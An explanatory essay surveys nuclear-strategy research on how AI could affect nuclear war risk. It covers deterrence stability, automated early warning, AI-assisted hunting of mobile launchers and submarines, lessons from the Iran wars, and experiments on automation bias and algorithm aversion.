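# What nuclear strategy analysts see as the realistic risks of AI in nuclear systems

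## Nuclear stability, the machines already in use, and the analysts' main camps

Since about 2018, researchers in nuclear strategy have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the likelihood of nuclear war. Their central claim is that AI can make such a war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. A government may fear that a rival's software can find its missiles, officers may believe a mistaken computer assessment, or a crisis may move too fast for leaders to question one. Experts convened in 2017 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, focused on more ordinary problems than the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent machines, as Geist and Lohn (2018) call it in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The central claim has changed little since. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start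 a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could magnify the blind spots of human judgement, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis.

Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, found it hard to imagine AI alone as the deciding trigger of nuclear use. Political tension, a lack of communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much. On this view, AI aggravates a danger that already exists.

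### Deterrence and the kinds of stability

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both built forces that could survive an all-out attack and still destroy the attacker. The result was mutual assured destruction, in which starting a nuclear war would ruin the side that started it. Neither government liked it. Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons useless, and the Soviet Union set up an elaborate civil defence programme.

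Mutual assured destruction depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. States protect that ability by putting missiles in hardened silos, on submarines, or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire a ballistic missile and survive by moving. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a test that the strategist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960, under which the balance is stable only if neither side can use a first strike to take away the other's power to strike back.

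Strategic stability is the wider condition in which rival nuclear powers have no significant incentive to strike first or provoke each other. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale. First-strike stability holds when no state could launch a surprise attack without seriously fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders are afraid to look weak and each side moves nuclear forces as a signal. Arms race stability plays out over years and holds when neither side has a military advantage it could exploit.

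A measure that improves one kind of stability can damage another. If a state arranges its forces so that any detected attack brings an immediate and massive response, an enemy has nothing to gain from a surprise attack, and first-strike stability improves. In a crisis, though, both sides may put bombers in the air and send submarines to sea, and a sensor may fail or an operator may misread a manoeuvre. The same arrangement could then turn the error into a war before anyone could discover the mistake. Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation ideal for deterring a first strike but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

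Launch on warning, the practice of firing in response to a detected attack before its warheads arrive, creates a milder form of the same tension. The enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos, so it gains little from surprise. But leaders must decide whether to fire based on sensor readings alone, before any explosion has confirmed them.

AI could upset these arrangements without making nuclear war winnable. Geist and Lohn argue that it would be enough for AI to cast doubt on whether retaliation would come at some level of conflict. Boulanin and colleagues add that a rival's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, could create that doubt before any system is finished.

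Analysts also distinguish two ways a state can escalate unintentionally. Accidental escalation is an act the state did not intend to commit, for instance because equipment malfunctioned, someone blundered, or commanders lacked full control of their forces. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses an adversary's red line without the actor knowing it. A missile launched by a software fault would be accidental escalation. A conventional strike on a radar would be inadvertent escalation if the attacker did not know that the radar also served the enemy's nuclear warning network. Better engineering can reduce the risk of the software fault, but it would not prevent the radar strike, which results from the attacker's incomplete knowledge of the enemy. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tension between states many times.

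### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to warn and command its nuclear forces. The chain begins with early warning, in which satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars follow the objects in flight. Computers turn these signals into tracks on a display. Operators judge whether the tracks are real, senior officers confer, and a political leader decides whether to fire. An order to fire travels over protected links to the crews, who launch the missile. The missile then steers itself to its target.

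Much of this has been automated for decades. Boulanin and colleagues trace the automation to the 1960s, when both superpowers began to automate threat detection, planning for sending launch orders, the in-flight refuelling of bombers, and missile targeting and guidance. The superpowers automated early warning so that leaders would get radar information sooner and have longer to think about a counterstrike.

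People continued to assess warnings and make the decisions, and past false alarms show why. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts displayed a massive Soviet strike. The missile force received a preliminary warning, and the entire North American interceptor force went on alert. Meanwhile, officers convened a threat-assessment conference, checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, and found no sign of an attack. A software simulation of a Soviet strike had somehow passed into the live display. On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing, and again the raw data showed nothing. A single failed computer chip had caused the error. In both cases the officers could check the computer's conclusion against the raw data, which becomes harder if software has already merged the data before anyone looks at it.

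Planners considered taking people out of the decision chain only where nobody would be able to act. This could happen in missile defence, where there is too little time for a person to respond, or after the national leadership had been destroyed, which is why the Soviet Union deployed its Perimetr system in 1985. The nuclear field has otherwise been conservative about computing. American forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations in 2016, and reportedly replaced them only in 2019.

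### Rules, learned patterns and language

"Automation" covers several kinds of software that fail in different ways. A rule-based system, such as an airliner autopilot or the control system in a nuclear power plant, follows if-then instructions written by people. Such software is reliable in predictable settings, and an engineer can read its rules, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that it often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee.

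Machine learning replaces the written rules with training. Engineers give the system many examples, and it adjusts itself until it can sort new cases. It can pick up patterns that nobody could have spelled out, which is why it attracts people who must interpret radar and satellite data. But an adversary can craft inputs that make a trained network misidentify an object with high confidence, or can tamper with the training data so that the system learns to classify things incorrectly. Often the system's designers cannot explain a particular output. For these reasons, Boulanin and colleagues thought machine learning too unpredictable for nuclear command and control. They also observed that ordinary rule-based software would be enough to automate command further, so a state that wanted to do this would not have to wait for better AI.

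Language models are machine-learning systems trained on very large bodies of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. A conventional classifier might label a radar track "missile" or "not missile", whereas a language model can write a page of fluent but possibly wrong advice on what the track means and what to do about it. The field's founding studies appeared before such models came into general use. Horowitz and colleagues mostly meant rule-based software when they wrote about autonomous systems, and Geist and Lohn took their examples of rapid progress from programs that played Go and StarCraft. The RAND participants discussed decision-support systems at length. This software, which analyses information and advises people but does not act itself, was the closest the studies came to the language models of 2026.

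### AI in nuclear operations by 2026

Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that the Pentagon's work on AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its work on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including on the cybersecurity of NC3.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the incoming data. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence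 data and find connections that analysts might miss. Outside early warning, the Air Force wants a single AI interface to its maintenance records for the ageing Minuteman III missiles, as TechRadar reported in August 2026 in *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Those records are now spread across some 60 disconnected systems.

Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command and is responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal, has described AI as a source of decision-support tools and wargaming systems that will not replace humans for key decisions. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also quotes him saying the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies into use. These are mostly aims and development projects, so they provide much less information about the systems in use today than about American officials' plans.

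*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, sounds more urgent than Scharre and Depp. It describes AI as already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests, because Scharre and Depp were describing the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts everything that shapes what a leader knows in a crisis, including tools that armed forces adopted for conventional war. The wider scope is better for judging risk, because the mechanisms that worry analysts mostly work through information. Scharre and Depp report that China joined the United States in November 2024 in declaring that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. This declaration,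 the main diplomatic step so far, protects the final decision but doesn't settle how much of the warning and analysis before it comes from machines.

States disclose very little about the role of AI in their nuclear forces. Boulanin and colleagues reviewed the plans of the eight declared nuclear-armed states and found few official details. Some reports held that Russia had upgraded Perimetr, but outsiders could not determine whether the upgrade involved AI. The public evidence from 2026 is overwhelmingly American, but the lack of disclosure by Russia, China or Pakistan does not show restraint.

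### How the founding studies reached their conclusions

With so little on the record, early researchers relied on structured expert judgement and theory. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on what AI might do to nuclear security by 2040. The 16 participants in Santa Monica, many of them RAND researchers, worked from hypothetical futures, including one in which Russia had gained a significant lead in strategic weapons and another in which Pakistan had turned back an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons. They specified each side's forces and looked for uses of AI that would tempt the states involved. A San Francisco workshop brought together 19 people, a mix of prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. The last group, 15 people in Arlington, Virginia, included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State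 Department, who had to say how they would handle the problems the earlier groups had raised.

SIPRI's wider two-year project held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and a transregional one in New York. It published the participants' views in 2019 and 2020 in three edited volumes, on the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. Boulanin and colleagues brought these views together in June 2020 and added their own country-by-country survey of military AI. They started from the hypothesis that the effects would differ by region, because AI that strengthens a dominant power could weaken stability, while the same technology could restore a balance if its weaker rival had it.

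Horowitz and colleagues used deterrence theory and the history of accidents and automation to examine nuclear command and control, uninhabited vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and conventional autonomous systems that might threaten nuclear forces. They argued that the more a state fears for its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept in automating its forces, a prediction that others can check. They thought well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. They named automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, as one of the main dangers.

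None of these studies measured a change in the probability of war, and none could have. They are most useful for describing how things might go wrong. When experts from different fields independently identified the same mechanism, their agreement is some evidence for it.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

The RAND participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but disagreed about how or why. Geist and Lohn sorted their opinions into three camps.

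Complacents expected little to change. They thought that finding hidden launchers among decoys, or interpreting the signs of a coming nuclear attack, would still be too hard for AI in 2040 because the data were too thin and the problems too complex. They regarded some of these tasks as so broad that a machine able to outdo humans at them would have to outdo humans at nearly everything. They tended to think more about technology than about strategy. Geist and Lohn suspected that their workshops under-represented this view, since the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. The assumption that general ability would stay out of reach now looks weak. The argument about data has held up better, because there has still never been a nuclear exchange from which machines or people could learn.

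Alarmists believed that AI would endanger existing forces or upset the balance enough to cause grave concern, and some of them would not entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. Several participants had seen earlier attempts to build such algorithms firsthand, and remembered that the results were inept and failed to account for the emotional and ethical side of a decision. Alarmists also argued that a state that merely believes its rival can track its launchers comes under pressure to strike first or build more weapons, whether or not the technology works.

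Subversionists focused on how an adversary could fool AI systems. Small, inexpensive manipulations had repeatedly fooled machine-learning systems in demonstrations, and these participants expected that weakness to last for years. Its effect on stability depends on who exploits it. A state that is confident it can fool an enemy's tracking software may stop worrying about its missiles, which makes the balance more stable, but one that believes it can blind an enemy's warning system may decide that a first strike is possible. In San Francisco, this disagreement ran partly along professional lines. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces, and a group that included a leading expert on machine-generated fakes replied that the side being tracked would always be able to deceive the side tracking it.

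Participants did agree that the danger would be greatest just after AI first makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely, and would gradually decline as the systems improve and people learn their limits. If the American warning and decision-support projects of 2024 to 2026 enter service, each will begin with this period of higher risk.

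## The view that AI threatens retaliatory forces and shortens the time to decide

Russia and China rely heavily on mobile launchers for their second-strike capability, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. These forces survive because an enemy cannot find them all at once. Many analysts who worry about AI start from the fear that it could make finding them all possible.

An attacker already collects more satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Machine learning could combine these data and pick out probable launchers or submarines, leaving a much smaller area to search and bomb. A nuclear-armed state that hears about the technology begins to fear counterforce attacks, which target its nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. It may build more weapons in the hope that some survive, or adopt launch on warning. In a crisis it might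 fire first because it expects to lose its arsenal if it waits. Any of these moves makes its rival less safe and leads the rival to respond.

Geist and Lohn describe an American project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, that sought to use AI against Soviet mobile launchers. Its rule-based software would have turned reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. In 2020 the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, reported in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that the search for such weapons was "spilling over into the nuclear arena". In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the appeal of using AI in this search. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can gather pictures of them and data on their speed and weight,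 then train software to recognise them. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, nonetheless doubt that AI will break deterrence.

### Hitting a launcher that keeps moving

An attacker that has found a launcher must still hit it, and the launcher can drive off while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to calculate how many weapons this would take. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, each weapon's speed, and the radius within which it would destroy a launcher. If a Trident missile arrives ten minutes after the last update of the launcher's position, the attacker needs three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher. With accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, it needs only one or two. At flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be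 enough.

Delay in striking a mobile launcher matters because the area where it could be grows with the square of the time since it was last located. Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher drives at 30 km/h in an unknown direction. After 10 minutes it could be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position, an area of 79 square km. After 30 minutes the radius is 15 km and the area is 707 square km, nine times as large. To cover the smaller circle with three warheads, each would have to be able to destroy a launcher up to about 4.3 km away. Covering the larger circle would take at least 12 such warheads, and in practice more, because the areas they destroy have to overlap.

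RAND's model may assume a faster or slower launcher than this one. The model comes from unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, and Geist and Lohn do not state the launcher speed it assumes, so outsiders cannot check how much the warhead counts depend on that speed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), who also led the 2019 study of automation and nuclear stability, answers the fear of tracking mainly by arguing that launchers would move before an attacker could hit them. The attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its weapons and fire them. AI can speed up the tracking and the data transfer, but it does little about the flight time, which leaves launchers time to move unless the weapon can correct its course on the way or is fired from nearby.

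The location of the attacker's weapons therefore matters as much as the quality of its software. Geist and Lohn conclude that a credible threat to mobile launchers requires forces based very close to them, and that even then the chance to strike would last only minutes. A state that saw such forces gathering on its borders might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep these weapons a certain distance from the launchers. Inspectors could check such an agreement far more easily than what a rival's software can do.

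The attacker also needs sensors that can track a launcher continuously. MacDonald (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated radar satellites tracking launchers and then modelled attacks on a peer and on a weaker adversary. Tracking required 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender could foil it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, similarly concluded that simple countermeasures cast doubt on a proposed American radar system's ability to track China's DF-31 missiles persistently, though the American arsenal is so large that the missiles' survival is not guaranteed.

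Lalwani gives examples of low-tech countermeasures, such as netting over roads or dummy vehicles that look and drive like launchers. AI may also help the side hiding its forces. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist has since argued that AI could improve military deception and serve as a "fog of war machine".

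### The hunt for launchers in Iran

Two recent wars have tested parts of this argument, though against conventional missiles. In June 2025 Israel set out to destroy Iran's mobile launchers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Is the Hunt Back On?* that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of Iran's pre-war force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation had 150 missiles, and the later ones only tens. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military, had smuggled attack drones into the country, and controlled the air. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that Iran's weak air defences let Israeli aircraft hit launchers as they left their underground bases and block the tunnels behind them. This fits RAND's finding that the attacker has to be close, but it is much weaker evidence about AI.

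AI played a larger part in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture and recommends targets and weapons. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

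Many launchers still survived. More than a month into the war, the Israeli news site Ynet reported in *US intelligence* that American agencies thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials estimated that about 25% were still in operation, not counting buried ones. CNN's sources said in an April report, carried by the local station KQ2, that Iranian crews had made their launchers hard to track by moving them after firing. By early May the American estimate had risen to about 70%, according to New York Times reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Iran had by then regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites, which may explain some of the increase.

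These figures are a poor test of tracking software. The Pentagon was short of bunker-busting bombs and often sealed the entrances to underground sites instead of destroying what was inside, so some launchers survived in places the Americans had already found. The war does show that a strong air force with AI-assisted targeting can still fall far short of destroying all its targets after weeks of bombing, and against a nuclear power it would have to destroy them all within minutes or hours.

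Among the major powers, China appears to face the most serious danger. CSIS adapted a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to simulate an American nuclear strike. None of China's present silos survived. In the 2030s, even a larger mobile force on high alert was left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer would survive in peacetime, when the launchers are in their garrisons. CSIS attributes this vulnerability mainly to China's own choices, such as building silos that commercial satellites can photograph, but still considers such an attack very difficult. The United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia, and it could not count on controlling the air over China. Even thirty 425-kiloton warheads would devastate American cities.

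### Submarines and the cost of searching the sea

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. In the version of the threat that Winter-Levy finds most plausible, software would combine faint evidence from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones would patrol continuously to fill gaps in coverage.

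Horowitz doubts that the drones could do it. They would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but their size limits the power they can carry, and signals travel badly under water. Britain's and China's submarines must pass through known chokepoints, but even there so many sensors would be needed that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Horowitz grants that the risk would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. AI has advanced faster than some of the forecasts he cites, though better software does not let a small drone carry more power. In a 2017 survey, the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years before machines could do mathematical research, and they were doing it by 2026.

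History offers the other side some support, since the sea has hidden some submarine fleets much better than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. According to CSIS, China's Type 094 submarines today are about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones.

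Pimpale (2026) makes the boldest case that these obstacles will be overcome, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale argues that disarming a major power has always been possible in principle but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that escaped. Whether such a defence is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to cancel each extra weapon with what the other side spends to buy it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker, but if AI brings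 the interceptor down to $100,000, the defender spends only a tenth as much.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that hardware would become ten times cheaper. Pimpale uses figures from two American rocket companies, where research and development make up 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so hardware would become only two or three times cheaper. To become ten times cheaper, parts and manufacturing would also have to cost far less. Pimpale expects much of this to happen because testing and design account for most of the cost of a specialised part. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

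Even the full saving would answer only half of MacDonald's objection, because radar satellites would cost tens of billions of dollars instead of hundreds, but netting and decoys would still be cheap.

### Acting on a capability that may not exist

The technical replies concern the attacker, who has to be nearly certain of success. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who is 90% confident of finding every submarine still has strong reason not to strike. But a government that depends on its missiles for survival will find a one-in-ten chance of being disarmed intolerable, and will act long before the chance becomes a certainty. Tracking software can therefore do harm through what governments believe it can do, as the RAND workshops' Alarmists argued. Geist and Lohn even suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. The stronger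 state could also use the fear of being disarmed to extract concessions in a crisis without firing anything.

American policy gives rivals more reason to worry. Winter-Levy notes that the United States has long threatened its enemies' nuclear forces to limit the damage they could do, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic strategists consider this pointless and dangerous, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would be catastrophic. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider that the US government might think it worthwhile to destroy only part of their arsenals.

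Software is also hard to observe. Other countries can see a new fleet of satellites, but they would not know if a rival's intelligence agency had greatly improved its analysis of data it already collects. Governments must then guess at a rival's capabilities, and a cautious one will lean towards a high estimate. As Boulanin and colleagues warned, relations can therefore deteriorate before any country has fielded AI in a nuclear role.

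States have behaved roughly as the argument predicts. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think it changed its mind because it feared for the mobile launchers. Russia has since invested in the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile that would be unlikely to survive a first strike and so puts pressure on leaders to launch during an attack. China is building about 350 new silos. North Korea may be next. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that it will draw on Iran's experience by adding launchers, decoys and small bunkers. The paper also says North Korea may be tempted to send its missiles into the field earlier in a crisis, a move that can look like preparation to fire even when it is meant to protect them.

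Accurate American missiles, missile defence and conventional strike weapons had alarmed Moscow and Beijing before machine learning had much practical use. So while the record is good evidence that governments respond when they fear losing their deterrent, it is weak evidence that AI has been the reason so far.

The steps states take to protect their nuclear deterrent carry risks even if the deterrent survives. Winter-Levy points out that mobile launchers have more accidents when they drive faster, and a state that gives junior commanders authority to fire in case the enemy cuts their communications has more people who could start a war by mistake.

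### War at machine speed

AI could also put pressure on nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. In Iran, according to Klare, Maven could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that such tools helped leaders to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed enemy facing such rapid attacks might fear losing its army, its communications or its leaders before it could consider its options. Horowitz explains how this could push a government towards launch on warning, or towards pre-delegation, in which it authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Haste also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgement when they most need to deliberate.

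SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) focuses on two uses of AI outside nuclear systems: decision-support systems and autonomy in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. Both matter because states mix their conventional and nuclear equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either kind of missile. An AI-assisted cyberattack meant only to win a conventional battle could therefore cause inadvertent escalation if it targeted a satellite that serves both purposes. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

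The danger depends on how each state keeps its weapons and on the size of its arsenal. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, so a hurried misreading could be fatal. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which forces a delay before any launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but think that smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. They describe these mechanisms but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

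Horowitz replies that nuclear planners have always had to consider losing a conventional war. Many scenarios for nuclear use begin with a battlefield disaster, so a state's plans already allow for stress and short deadlines, and a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices, which makes them less likely to hand launch authority to others. This argument is persuasive for a state with secure forces and separate command networks. Horowitz concedes that it is less persuasive where conventional and nuclear command share equipment, because an attacker may damage the nuclear side unintentionally. It also offers little reassurance if the state plans to respond to a conventional disaster by using nuclear weapons early. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* warns that a sustained conventional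 air campaign could quickly cross North Korea's nuclear threshold.

### Whether faster detection buys time

The superpowers first automated early warning to give leaders more time, and Horowitz argues that AI could give them still more. A president who learned of a launch sooner would have less reason to order a hasty strike in response to a false alarm. Geist and Lohn likewise hoped that more reliable warning would reduce the tension between being ready to retaliate and avoiding accidents.

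Software that detects launches faster would give leaders more time to decide, but only a little. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Software that confirmed the launch two minutes earlier would add two minutes to the decision. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast leave much less time. Pimpale estimates that one on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes.

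The two claims about speed can both be true because they concern different periods. Faster warning gives leaders more time between detecting a missile and having to respond. Faster conventional war shortens the days or hours they have to negotiate or work out what the enemy intends before anyone launches, and this loss could be much larger than the minutes gained from faster warning.

States also would not benefit equally. Geist and Lohn warn that better intelligence calms a rivalry only if both sides have it, since the weaker side would otherwise feel exposed and grow more suspicious. Faster software also needs sensor data to analyse, and CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit.

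## The view that people will trust machine warnings and advice too much

Extra minutes of warning help only if someone uses them to question what the computers report. Most nuclear-armed states promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. This safeguard works only if that person would notice a mistake and refuse to approve it. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen follows the rule without making anyone safer. Analysts who worry about automation bias doubt that officers would catch mistakes, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually reliable.

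The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system dates from September 1983. Soviet satellites reported American missiles on their way, but the watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, notes that Petrov followed instinct more than protocol and that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles on his display, and that he had little faith in the new satellite system.

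In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz fears that AI could remove this safeguard. A military that trusted its software might cut the number of watch officers, or the officers might stay but assume the software was right. Petrov's doubts helped him catch the error. An officer with a better system would see fewer false alarms, but would also have less reason to doubt a serious one.

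### People with a machine to advise them

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments during a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those without the aid did better at monitoring. Volunteers who had the aid missed events that it did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Horowitz cites the study as evidence that a machine can cause mistakes even when it only advises.

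Similar errors killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the shootdowns partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and its method of telling friend from foe, and partly to established practice, which favoured the automated settings. The crews were doing roughly what their organisation expected, so teaching individual operators to be sceptical would not have been enough.

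Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most likely to rely on a machine. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

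People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answers after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people overconfident in it, while more knowledge seems to make them careful. But these figures count switches after both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often they followed wrong advice.

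In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at how people responded to right and wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI contradicted their first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These shares are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to about 8% and 18%.

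Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the output of the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The cadets' results suggest that training helps, but recognising aircraft in a survey is very different from judging a missile warning when a country's survival is at stake. The study also could not detect errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault that the computer had not mentioned. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied, so improving the software may make its users less watchful.

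### Fear and the meaning of an alarm

How much people should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, and in 1983 Soviet leaders thought an attack quite possible. In 1981 the KGB had launched VRYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights on late in government ministries, and a computer model weighed thousands of measures of American and Soviet strength. But headquarters wanted evidence of a coming attack and showed little interest in evidence against one. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe themselves. Leaders in Moscow took the reports as confirmation of their fears. VRYAN used no machine learning, but software trained on such reports would reproduce their bias and make it look more objective.

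An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the prior chance of attack matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any one occasion is 1 in 100,000. Ten million occasions would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of all alarms would be real.

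If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100, ten thousand occasions would again include 100 attacks and produce 99 true alarms, but only about 10 false ones. About 91% of alarms would be real, even with the same equipment.

A second sensor of the same quality changes the odds again, as long as its errors are independent of the first one's:

| Chance of attack beforehand | Chance it is real after one alarm | If a second sensor also gives an alarm | If the second sensor shows nothing |
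|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The raw data gave American officers an independent check of this kind in 1979 and 1980. Sensors whose data pass through the same software are not independent, so agreement between them would prove little.

The example also shows why a programme like VRYAN is dangerous. If leaders believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will be 91% sure of an attack after an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real.

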